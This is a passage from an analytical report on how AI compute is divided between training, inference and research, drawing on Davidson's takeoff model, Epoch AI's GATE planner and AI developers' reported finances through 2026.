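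Shares set by fixed rules don't respond to how valuable compute is in each use. Davidson calls his treatment of investment "hacky" and lists the missing incentives among the limitations of his framework. The limit on training is the clearest example of the problem. In his best-guess scenario, the largest training run never uses more than about a tenth of the world's compute, even though by the time developers have trained AI that can do every cognitive task, the world has enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of it, or over a thousand for every person alive.

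Suppose one owner controlled all of this compute and raised the training share from 10% to 50% during takeoff. The largest run would be five times as large, a gain equal to about two years of progress at the rate after the limit binds. The compute left for running AI would fall by 44%, but this would reduce output very little because running compute is so plentiful. A profit-seeking owner would therefore devote much more compute to training than the rule allows.

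Competition partly justifies the limit. If five developers split the world's compute equally and each used half its share for one large run, the largest run would use 10% of the world's total. But the other four runs would use another 40%, which the simulation treats as available for running AI.

The rule is also hard to justify just before wake-up, when AI could add well over $2 trillion a year to output but investment has not yet started growing faster. A company that expected even a small part of that income would increase its investment sooner.

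Plentiful running compute also gives developers a reason to use test-time compute instead of larger training runs. Davidson estimates that this could reduce the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. In his example, a training run falls 2 orders of magnitude short, but there is enough compute to run 100 billion copies of the fully trained system. Giving the weaker system more time to think might let it do as much work as one billion copies of the stronger one. The draft left this trade-off off by default. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a critique of the draft, argues that it should be on because the results are so sensitive to it. Including it brings full automation forward by about five years in the best-guess scenario, and the published summary cites it as one reason for the 2043 median.

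### Changes since 2023

Investment has not followed the simulated order of events. *Takeoff speeds report* puts the largest training run in mid-2022 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, an increase of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year in physical compute alone. Davidson expected roughly this growth rate only after wake-up, and for effective compute, which also includes better algorithms. Yet AI companies' revenue is still far below $3 trillion a year. Although revenue understates what AI could do, the comparison suggests that investors responded to AI's potential much earlier than the 6% rule implies.

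Reviewers have disagreed about which way the forecasts are wrong. Kannegieter offers five arguments for later median dates. The reviewer of the draft thought that new techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning could bring full automation within the decade. Without one, the reviewer thought, takeoff could be slower than simulated, because Davidson may have underestimated the FLOP gap.

Later work has changed the method more than the 2023 numbers. In comments on *GATE*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt says Davidson's more recent models are simpler than the original. He thinks *GATE* better represents how income from automation pays for new chip factories. *GATE* also has a planner choose the shares instead of presetting them, and uses adjustment costs to stop investment from rising too quickly.

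## What happens when a simulation chooses the split to maximise welfare?

In Davidson's simulation, the training share follows preset rules even when compute would be worth much more in another use. *GATE* instead models a social planner who controls the whole world economy, knows how compute leads to automation, and picks the shares that make people best off over time. Real economies have no such planner, but the planner's choices provide a benchmark for an economy whose markets work well.

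### The planner's problem

Each year the planner divides output among consumption, AI chips, research on better chips, research on better algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner also divides effective compute between training and running AI on each task, and assigns people to tasks. Two limits apply:

- consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output
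- training compute + inference compute on all tasks ≤ stock of effective compute

The planner can't assign inference compute to a task that AI is not yet able to do. At the default settings, output is:

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, and L is the composite of complementary tasks introduced earlier, in which digital workers are added to the people doing the same task. A is all other technology, which *GATE* holds constant. Growth in output per person must therefore come from more capital or more AI labour.

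The planner maximises the sum over all future years t of:

e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, β is the discount rate of 5%, and n is population growth of 0.25% a year. Population growth partly offsets discounting because more people benefit in later years. The constant η determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. At the default of 1.45, each doubling of consumption adds 27% less welfare than the doubling before it. The sum doesn't include compute, so training and inference affect welfare only through the consumption they eventually make possible.

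### How the program finds the best plan

The full problem has no algebraic solution, so the program uses gradient descent, the general method developers also use to train AI models. It starts with a guess for every year and calculates the resulting welfare. It then works out how a small change in each number would affect the result, shifts all the numbers in the direction that raises welfare, and repeats until the improvements become negligible or it reaches a step limit.

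For each year, the program divides output into five shares and compute into two. Each set of shares must add up to one, so only five numbers per year can vary freely. The simulation covers 160 years, so the program adjusts 800 numbers at once, but it reports only the first 80 years. If the simulation ended in year 80, the planner would stop training and investing as that date approached. The extra 80 years keep this distortion out of the results.

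Simple formulas settle the remaining choices. When people can move freely between jobs, which is the default, the planner spreads them evenly over the tasks they still do. Inference compute is best divided when the last FLOP adds equally to output on every task that AI does. If one digital worker on a task takes R FLOP a year, this condition gives:

- digital workers on the task ∝ R^(−0.61)
- compute for the task ∝ R^0.39

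The exponent 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If a digital worker needs 1,000 times as much compute on one task as on another, the more compute-intensive task gets 1/66 as many workers but 15 times as much compute. The hardest tasks therefore use most of the inference compute, because neglecting them would hold back output.

Gradient descent can stop at a plan that beats every similar plan but isn't the best one overall. To catch this, the program also solves a simplified problem with a single set of decisions for each phase of automation. If the simplified plan yields higher welfare, the main solution must be wrong. Another check changes the welfare formula at very high consumption, where the formula is so flat that it gives the program little guidance. Epoch AI still warns that some results may be optimisation errors, and suggests changing the parameters slightly to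 see whether a surprising result persists.

### One more FLOP of training or inference

When the welfare-maximising plan gives compute to both training and inference, the last FLOP of each adds the same amount to welfare. Inference adds digital workers this year, while training raises output only later, by widening the range of tasks that AI can do and reducing the compute needed for hard ones.

Suppose, for example, that accumulated training has reached 10^33 effective FLOP and inference receives 10^33 a year. With the default formulas for automation and running costs, AI can do 85% of tasks if it uses as much extra inference as possible. The planner would use it on only about 70%, because beyond that point the compute needed to run a digital worker is worth more on other tasks than the human labour it would save. People do the remaining 30%, and the labour composite is 16 times as large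 as it would be without AI. Tasks that depend on extra inference take about 97% of the inference compute.

From this position, another 10^33 FLOP a year of inference would raise the labour composite by 10%, compared with 22% for another 10^33 FLOP of training. The training would also keep helping in later years, while the planner would have to supply the inference again each year.

Nearly all of the gain from training comes from lower running costs. At the default exchange rate of 2, 1% more training reduces the compute per digital worker by 2% on every task that depends on extra inference. One more FLOP of training is then worth this many FLOP of inference per year:

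2 × 0.97 × (yearly inference compute)/(accumulated training compute)

In the example this comes to 1.95. AI can do 85% of tasks, but the planner isn't yet using it on all of them, so raising that share would not help by itself. Doubling accumulated training makes AI worth using on 72% of tasks, up from 70%, because it reduces running costs.

The value of a further FLOP of training falls as training accumulates, so the planner eventually stops raising the training share. With an exchange rate of 1.95, a discount rate of 5%, and compute growing 2.7-fold a year, the earlier formula for a growing economy gives a rough estimate of 65% for the share at which this happens. The planner's welfare formula values later doublings less, which would lower the estimate by a few percentage points.

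### How the training share changes over time

*GATE* charts the division of compute during a simulation, and its interactive version plots it for any parameters the user chooses. The paper's text gives no numbers for the chart, and the documentation describes the simulated share only at the end of automation. The model's formulas still show what should push the share up or down in each phase.

The case for training is strong at the start, because the compute stock of about 10^28 FLOP a year is already far more than the first 10% of tasks need. If the planner left 1% of it for inference, the labour composite would be 0.9% smaller than if all of it went to inference, and output would be 0.6% smaller. The other 99% could go to training while reducing consumption very little.

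This training has no effect on output until the total passes about 10^28 FLOP. Using 99% of the starting compute stock, the planner would reach that total in about 14 months, even if the stock didn't grow. So in this model it makes sense to start with a training share close to 100%. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 50% to 74% of their compute for all R&D combined, but unlike the planner, they have paying customers to serve.

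Inference becomes much more valuable once AI can take on new tasks, because every new task needs digital workers and the hard ones need a lot of compute. The training share should then fall from its initial peak. The estimate of about 65% applies to this phase, although the share would vary as compute growth speeds up or slows down.

According to Epoch AI, the training share falls to zero once AI can do every task, because the main value of training in the model is to make more tasks automatable. This fits the model's formulas only if AI can do every task without extra inference. With the maximum extra inference, AI can do every task once accumulated training reaches 10^34 FLOP, but a digital worker on the hardest task then needs 10^29 FLOP a year. Further training, up to 10^36.5 FLOP, would cut this to 10^24 FLOP a year, so the planner would have a strong reason to continue training up to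 that point.

Training also falls to zero because the simulation's list of tasks is fixed, so the result is little evidence of what developers would do. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI might do valuable work that no person can do, in which case training would remain useful. It expects the model to predict poorly both near full automation and afterwards.

### Headline results

*GATE* presents three main findings from its early simulations:

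| Result | Simulated value | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in compute | May exceed 10% of world output | About 50 times the level in early 2025 |
| Economic growth during automation | 2 to 20 times the usual rate | The usual rate is about 3% a year |
| Compute to automate most tasks | Available within two decades | Holds even with modest returns to research |

Growth at 20 times the usual rate would be 60% a year, which doubles output in about 18 months. Growth speeds up with automation because each step removes a larger part of what is holding output back. If AI labour is unlimited and people move to the remaining tasks, going from 50% to 60% automation raises the ceiling on the labour composite by a factor of 1.8, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by a factor of 5.8. The gains in output arrive over roughly a decade.

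The finding about automation requires effective compute to grow much more slowly than it has in recent years. In the model, AI can do half of all tasks once accumulated training reaches about 10^30.7 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Reaching that level in 20 years requires growth of only 1.8-fold a year. The finding therefore depends mainly on the assumed automation thresholds and on the assumption that enough compute will eventually automate any task. It also covers all the tasks AI could do, and the planner may have enough compute to use AI for far fewer of them.

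The investment result is the hardest to reconcile with actual behaviour. At the default settings, the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. This is about 65 times the simulation's estimate of spending at the start of 2025, which comprises about $200 billion on compute, $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion on software research. *GATE* calls this prediction unrealistic and attributes it partly to the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment.

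### Why investment comes before income

The planner invests before AI earns money because compute takes time to accumulate and the expected benefit is very large. Suppose consumption would stay flat until full automation and then rise tenfold. With the default welfare formula, a year at the higher level adds about six times as much welfare as a 20% cut in today's consumption would remove in a year. Even after discounting, the planner would accept a 20% cut lasting 15 years if it brought the tenfold rise forward from year 19 to year 15.

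The timing of the eventual gain matters more than its size. A hundredfold rise in consumption would be worth only about a third more per year than a tenfold one, because extra consumption counts for less when people are already rich. Early investment is attractive because it brings the richer economy a few years sooner. Adjustment costs make fast expansion expensive, but at the default settings they don't stop the planner from spending a large part of output at once.

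This reasoning is less convincing for a private investor, who receives only part of the benefit and can't be sure that it will come. *GATE* has an optional setting for each of these problems. The setting for the first makes the planner underestimate the benefit of hardware and software research, by a factor of 8 by default. It does not apply to training, although competing developers also capture only part of the benefit from the models they train.

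The other setting makes the planner uncertain how far automation can go. In an example from Epoch AI, investors initially think there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and a 20% chance that there is no limit. They invest more cautiously because they see a 50% chance that the largest gains will never come. Once AI can do more than half of all tasks, they rule out the lowest limit and raise the probabilities of the other two possibilities.

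The two descriptions of this step differ. Epoch AI's example divides the rejected 50% equally between the remaining possibilities, which gives a 55% chance of an 80% limit and a 45% chance of no limit. The formula in *GATE* follows the standard rule of probability and keeps the remaining chances in their original ratio of three to two, which gives 60% and 40%. The example therefore makes investors somewhat more optimistic about full automation than the formula does.

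Uncertainty about how far automation can go should affect training more than inference. Digital workers on tasks that AI can already do produce output wherever the limit lies. Much of the value of early training comes from tasks that AI can't do yet, and that value disappears if those tasks prove impossible to automate. Investors who are unsure about the limit would have reason to invest less in total and to devote a smaller share of compute to training.

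### What other models optimise

Other calculations also choose the split by optimising something, but they differ in what they optimise and what they take as given.

| Calculation | What it optimises | What it takes as given | Split affects later hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's least-cost rule | Compute used over one model's life | The model's quality and use | No |
| Levi's solvable model | A weighted sum of training and inference terms | A fixed compute budget | No |
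| A monopolist's choice of model | Profit | What users will pay for quality | No |
| The growing-economy formula | Discounted utility from AI work | The growth rate of compute | No |
| *GATE* | Discounted utility from consumption | Automation thresholds and returns to research | Yes |

Levi's 2026 model came after *GATE* but addresses a narrower question. The best split of its fixed budget depends on how much weight training gets relative to inference, and someone has to choose that weight in advance. In *GATE*, the relative value of training and inference comes from their effects on consumption, and it changes as the economy automates more tasks.

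The least-cost rule and the planner can give similar splits while automation is under way. At an exchange rate of two, the rule puts two-thirds of compute into training, close to the rough estimate for the planner. They differ most at the beginning and the end. The planner starts by putting almost all compute into training so that AI can learn tasks it can't do yet. The rule has no such period because it holds the amount of use fixed. At the end, the planner stops training when it can no longer raise output, whereas a developer that applies the rule to each new model keeps training for as long as it releases new models.

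As the comparison with research showed, private firms have some reasons to train less than a planner would and others to train more. Competing firms could therefore choose a training share above or below the planner's.

*GATE* suggests that its results may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive, but lists the lack of firms and strategic behaviour among its main limitations. A version with competing developers would also produce wages and interest rates, which the planner's economy lacks. Interest rates would be especially useful for testing the model. If investors expected consumption to grow as fast as in these simulations, they would want to borrow against future income, and interest rates should rise well before automation does.

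## How does income from AI pay for more hardware?

*GATE*'s planner can devote a fifth of world output to AI before AI earns anything. A real developer has to pay for chips with money from customers, investors or lenders. Customers pay for inference, while training earns nothing until the new model is in use, so how the developer divides compute between them affects its income. Part of that income pays for more chips, which the developer uses to train better models and run more copies. Both can bring in further income.

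### A simple loop

Suppose a developer owns its chips and buys more with part of its revenue. Let v be its yearly revenue per dollar of replacement cost, which is what the same computing power would cost to buy today. Let q be the share of revenue that it spends on new chips, and δ the share of its chips that wears out each year. Then:

growth of the compute stock = q × v − δ

If the developer reinvests 75% of its revenue in chips, earns 80 cents a year per dollar of its chips' replacement cost, and loses 30% of its chips a year, its stock of chips grows by 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.3, or 30% a year. If it earned only 40 cents, its spending would just replace the chips it loses.

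Raising the training share lowers v unless revenue per serving chip rises. If v is 80 cents and half the chips serve customers, each dollar of serving chips brings in $1.60. At that rate, raising the training share from 50% to 60% cuts v to 64 cents and growth to 18%. To restore the old growth rate, the extra training has to improve the model enough to raise revenue per serving chip by a quarter.

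Falling prices for AI work also reduce v, unless each chip does enough extra work to make up for them. If v falls by 20% a year, the stock's annual growth drops from 30% to 18%, then 8%, then 1%, and then the stock starts to shrink.

How far prices fall depends partly on demand. Suppose customers buy twice as much AI work when the price falls by 29%. A developer that doubles its output and sells all of it then earns 41% more revenue. If better algorithms doubled the output, v also rises by 41%, because the developer has the same number of chips. If the developer doubled its output by buying twice as many chips, v falls by 29%. Better algorithms therefore help pay for hardware when demand responds this strongly to price, but they can reduce revenue when demand responds weakly.

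Outside finance lets the stock of chips grow faster than revenue alone would allow. If investors add 50 cents a year per dollar of chips, growth in the example rises from 30% to 80%. If a developer borrows this money rather than selling shares, it has to repay it, and chips lose value quickly. Under *GATE*'s starting assumptions, hardware efficiency improves by 27.5% a year, so a new chip with the same computing power costs 22% less after a year. If a developer borrows $100 for chips and 30% of them wear out, the rest are worth $55 a year later. Adding the $60 available from revenue gives $115, enough to repay the loan with 10% interest. If v were 60 cents instead of 80, the total would be only $100, which would repay the loan but leave nothing for interest.

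### Three ways to set investment

In *GATE*, a planner chooses investment based on future benefits and can pay for chips by reducing consumption across the whole economy, so current income from AI doesn't limit investment. The planner also doesn't need lenders, who might refuse funding after a disappointing year.

Other models leave out income by setting the path of spending or compute in advance. Davidson's simulation doubles spending on AI chips about every three years after wake-up, whether or not earlier chips have paid for themselves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also feeds preset estimates of future compute into its model. Its 2026 update forecasts revenue, but uses the forecast to estimate when AI could replace a developer's human programmers, not how many chips the developer can afford.

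For that estimate, the group compares the leading developer's revenue with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group then guesses how much revenue a developer would have when its AI could replace its programmers. The group acknowledges that this method ignores changes in the share of compute used for inference, even though that share affects revenue.

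Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues include a third approach in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which firms can invest only what they earn or raise. In their model, more capable AI raises income, which pays for the compute and data that make AI more capable. The income can be one firm's revenue or the output of the whole economy. They assume that investment rises in proportion to income. With algorithms held fixed, growth in training compute speeds up if 1% more training compute and data raises income by more than 1%, stays steady if income rises by exactly 1%, and slows if income rises by less. AI that does research adds another feedback loop, which can speed up growth further.

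Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on how much income rises as AI improves, but the AI Futures Project's figure allows a rough estimate. Based on the numbers in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the index. If 15 points bring ten times the revenue, then 1% more training compute brings about 1% more revenue, which is almost exactly the dividing line. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because revenue also grew for other reasons, such as new customers discovering existing products.

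Even for firms, past revenue is a poor guide to investment. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors have funded most of AI developers' spending, based on what they expect AI to earn. They ask for data on how the cost of finance changes as models improve. Without that data, modelers can include a limit on outside funding but have little basis for choosing its size.

### The cost of expanding quickly

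A single developer can buy more chips without much effect on their price. When every developer does so at once, suppliers need new factories, data centres and equipment. *GATE* represents this with an adjustment cost:

spending = Q/(χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × I × H/Q)^χ − 1)

Q is the existing stock in FLOP per year, H is the FLOP per year that a dollar normally buys, and I is what the new chips would cost at that normal price. The timescale *a* is two years by default, and the exponent χ is 4. A higher value of either makes rapid expansion more expensive.

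Let x be the new compute as a fraction of the existing stock. Dividing spending by I gives the average cost as a multiple of the normal price:

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1)/(8x)

For x = 0.3, this is (1.6^4 − 1)/2.4, or 2.3. For x = 1, it is (3^4 − 1)/8, or 10. The last chip costs much more than the average one, as the table shows.

| Compute added in a year, share of stock | Change in stock after 30% depreciation | Average cost (normal price = 1) | Cost of the last chip |
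|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 60% | +30% | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 100% | +70% | 10 | 27 |
| 260% | +230% | 71 | 238 |

The formula applies to all purchases, so even replacing worn-out chips costs 2.3 times the normal price. In the simple loop, with 60 cents to spend per dollar of chips, the developer could add only 28% to its stock. After depreciation, the stock would shrink by 2% instead of growing by 30%.

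The evidence for these defaults is limited. *GATE* bases the timescale on 635 chip-factory projects, which typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. It sets the exponent to 4 because AI chips seem harder to supply quickly than ordinary capital, for which it uses 2. Its documentation says that with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, a buyer who spends as much as the whole stock is worth loses around 70% to adjustment costs, but the formula gives a loss of 27%.

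The 30% depreciation rate comes mainly from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 graphics chips that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, though many installed in 2017 lasted longer. If modern chips depreciate at 15% a year, growth in the simple loop rises from 30% to 45%.

Actual growth has been far faster than these adjustment costs would suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With 30% depreciation, buyers have to add 260% of the opening stock each year (the last row of the table). If purchases and growth are continuous rather than yearly, the average cost is still 21 times the normal price.

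Nobody paid 71 times the normal price for chips in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that the world had roughly 12 to 17 million H100 equivalents at the end of that year. At the normal price of $30,000 each, the chips added during the year would have cost about $270 billion to $410 billion. At 71 times that price, they would have cost $19 trillion to $29 trillion, or around a fifth of world output.

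Part of the mismatch arises because the formula measures expansion in FLOP. If a factory makes the same number of chips but better ones, the formula counts this as expansion and raises the factory's costs. Factories can also switch some production from other chips to AI chips, which is faster than building new factories. Switching becomes harder as AI chips take up more of the capacity, so *GATE*'s costs may describe later growth better than growth so far.

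The steep adjustment costs also offset a mismatch in *GATE*'s starting values. Its initial stock of 10^28 FLOP a year would cost only $10 billion at the normal price, but initial spending on compute is $200 billion a year. Without adjustment costs, that spending would add 20 times the existing stock in the first year, but with them it adds about 1.3 times, so the stock roughly doubles after depreciation.

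### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Before 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic depended mainly on outside money. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports OpenAI's figures from documents a journalist obtained. Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market filing, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. For the third quarter of 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays press reports on OpenAI's investor presentation and gives Anthropic's results.

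| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | 30% | Leaked |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | 38% | Leaked |
| OpenAI | Jul – Sep 2026 | about $10 billion | $10.9 billion | 48% | Press reports |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% | Disclosed |
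| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% | Disclosed |
| Anthropic | Jan – Jun 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% | Disclosed |
| Anthropic | Jul – Sep 2026 | about $17 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% | Disclosed |

Operating losses leave out gains and losses on Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that a $72.4 billion charge in the first half of 2026 came mainly from the company's rising valuation and was not cash spent. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for that half-year at positive $3.9 billion. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't fully comparable. According to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some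 such sales.

Estimates of annual revenue often use a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. Reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion, but the company told investors that month it was about $50 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary, attributes the gap to partners' gross revenue. It also relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's outlook for the quarter.

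OpenAI's compute and revenue grew together from 2023 to 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* quotes its finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to over $20 billion. Friar argued that more compute would have brought in customers faster. But growing demand also leads a company to buy more compute, so these figures don't show how much revenue extra chips would produce.

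At $30,000 each, the 1.74 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost $52 billion, so its revenue run rate of $20 billion puts v at roughly 38 cents per dollar of chips. Even if OpenAI had spent all its revenue on hardware, its stock of chips would have grown by only 8% a year after depreciation. The stock tripled because investors and the owners of rented data centres paid for most of the expansion.

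Anthropic now earns more revenue per dollar of compute spending than it used to. According to Tom's Hardware, it earned $2.08 per dollar in the second quarter of 2026, then about $1.72 in the third, when compute spending grew faster than revenue. If a $40,000 chip costs $17,500 a year to rent, as in the earlier example, these figures imply annual revenue of about 91 and 75 cents per dollar of replacement cost, close to the 80 cents in the simple loop.

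### Outside money and future commitments

Both developers have promised to spend far more than they earn today. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, puts Anthropic's cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations at $518 billion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a wider count by *The New York Times* of as much as $807 billion over the coming decade, which includes agreements that are still conditional. The *Wall Street Journal* report puts OpenAI's planned compute spending at about $750 billion through the end of the decade.

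AI companies also get money from investors and lenders. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Jacobs. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report by *The Information*, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, $77 billion of the March round would remain after 2026, enough to cover a little under two years of losses of cash at the 2027 level.

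Chip owners also need financing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported $36 billion chip lease that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. Like a loan, such a lease commits a company to future payments, even if its reported debt doesn't rise.

According to Hindustan Times, Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. Some of their investment can therefore return to them as payments for compute. Those payments depend on investors continuing to supply money until customers pay enough to replace it.

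### Will income be enough?

One reason to expect AI companies' income to sustain the build-out is how fast it is growing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double their revenue in a year. But OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, while Anthropic's rose ninefold during 2025 and more than tripled again in the first quarter of 2026.

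Anthropic also earns much more from its customers than it spends on serving them. In the first half of 2026, it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference, partner fees and marketing. It says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that it cut prices without reducing its margins. Lower prices needn't weaken the loop if the company's costs fall as fast and customers buy enough extra work.

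On these figures, Anthropic's compute commitments look demanding but possible to meet. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. In the first half of 2026, compute cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue. To keep that share, it would need revenue of $187 billion a year, about 2.8 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue would reach that level in eight months if it kept growing as fast as in that quarter, or in a year and a half if it doubled each year.

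Income from AI may not keep paying for more hardware, because revenue growth can slow quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose 46% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. At the third-quarter rate, revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year, which is below the 5-fold to 7-fold rate that the AI Futures Project takes as its median. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue and could cut their spending. Because developers order capacity far ahead, a slowdown would leave them paying for chips that earn less than planned.

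OpenAI has less room for such a slowdown. CNA reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027. If its run rate starts the year at $50 billion and grows at a constant percentage rate, it must reach about $190 billion by the end of the year to meet that forecast. Yet the run rate reportedly did not grow in October and November 2026, even though OpenAI's spending had surged in the second half of the year. Two months are too short to establish a trend, but they show that more spending on compute doesn't immediately bring more revenue.

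Developers' revenue depends on what AI is worth to their customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, however, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. A rise of that size across the world economy would be worth nearly $900 billion a year. That is several times the yearly cost of both developers' commitments, though the developers would receive only part of it.

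Even if the two companies can pay for their current commitments, growth at the recent pace can't last. *GATE* estimates that major AI firms invested about $200 billion in compute in 2024. If chips keep improving by 27.5% a year, 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power requires spending to rise about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, spending would pass a tenth of world output in a little over four years. Local opposition may slow construction sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

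If outside money became scarce, developers would also have reason to devote a smaller share of compute to training. A higher cost of finance works like a higher discount rate, which favors inference because income from training comes later. In the earlier formula for a growing economy, with an exchange rate of one and compute growing at a rate of 0.3, raising the discount rate from 5% to 20% lowers the best training share from 46% to 38%. A company that couldn't raise money at all might have to cut training much further, since serving its existing customers would be its only source of cash.

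## How is compute divided when AI systems do AI research?

A developer that keeps chips for research gives up income it could earn from customers today. When people do the research, the developer pays them wages, and only their experiments need chips. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a developer that uses them has to divide its chips among four uses: training the next model, running experiments, running the automated researchers that design those experiments, and serving customers. Running an automated researcher is inference, but it produces a better algorithm rather than something a customer buys.

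### The split in the AI 2027 forecast

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, AI systems take over AI research within three years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how the leading developer would divide its compute.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
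| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Automated researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average stock (H100 equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

Experiments gain the most because Dean expects them to hold research back once labour is plentiful. The share for automated researchers stops at 6% because running more of them would take chips from experiments to add labour the developer doesn't need. Training takes less because the developer starts no large pre-training run in 2027 and mostly improves a model from 2026. Customers' share falls because the developer delays the release of its best models and uses them for its own research.

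Dean assigns 6% of compute in early 2027 to running 300,000 copies of a model with ten trillion parameters, each producing 230 tokens a second. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP a second, over three times the peak 16-bit rate of the 400,000 H100 equivalents in that share. Dean's estimate is based on memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic. Rounding the weights to four bits could close the gap on chips built for that precision, but only if the chips ran close to their peak rate, so 6% looks too low for that many copies.

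Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". Its starting point fits poorly with Epoch AI's later estimate that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs.

### How the elasticity sets the split

In the equation from Jones's *Growth and Ideas*, new ideas depend on the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. To include experiments, a modeller can replace the number of researchers with a composite called research effort:

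research effort = (a × N^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

N is research labour, whether from people or AI systems, and E is experiment compute. The constant a sets the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, σ, is again 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is one, the formula becomes N^a × E^(1−a), a Cobb-Douglas function. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, similarly multiplies labour and compute, each raised to a constant power, in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

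A developer gets the most research from its budget when the last dollar adds the same amount in either use. For this formula, that means:

- labour per unit of experiment compute ∝ (relative price of labour)^(−σ)
- spending on labour relative to experiments ∝ (relative price of labour)^(1−σ)

Suppose automated researchers come to need a hundredth as much chip time for a given amount of work, and σ is 0.5. The developer then uses 100^0.5, or ten, times as much labour per unit of experiment compute. Because each unit of labour needs a hundredth as much chip time, the compute used for labour falls tenfold relative to the compute used for experiments. If σ is one, the extra labour exactly offsets the saving in chip time, and the split doesn't change. If σ is above one, automated researchers take a growing share of compute as the chip time they need falls.

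The table shows a developer that starts with an even split between automated researchers and experiments and keeps its total research budget constant.

| Elasticity σ | Researchers' share of spending after a 100-fold price fall | Gain in research effort | Gain if researchers cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 2.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.87 | 35% | 7 times | about 175 times |
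| 1 | 50% | 10 times | no limit |
| 1.5 | 91% | 30 times | no limit |

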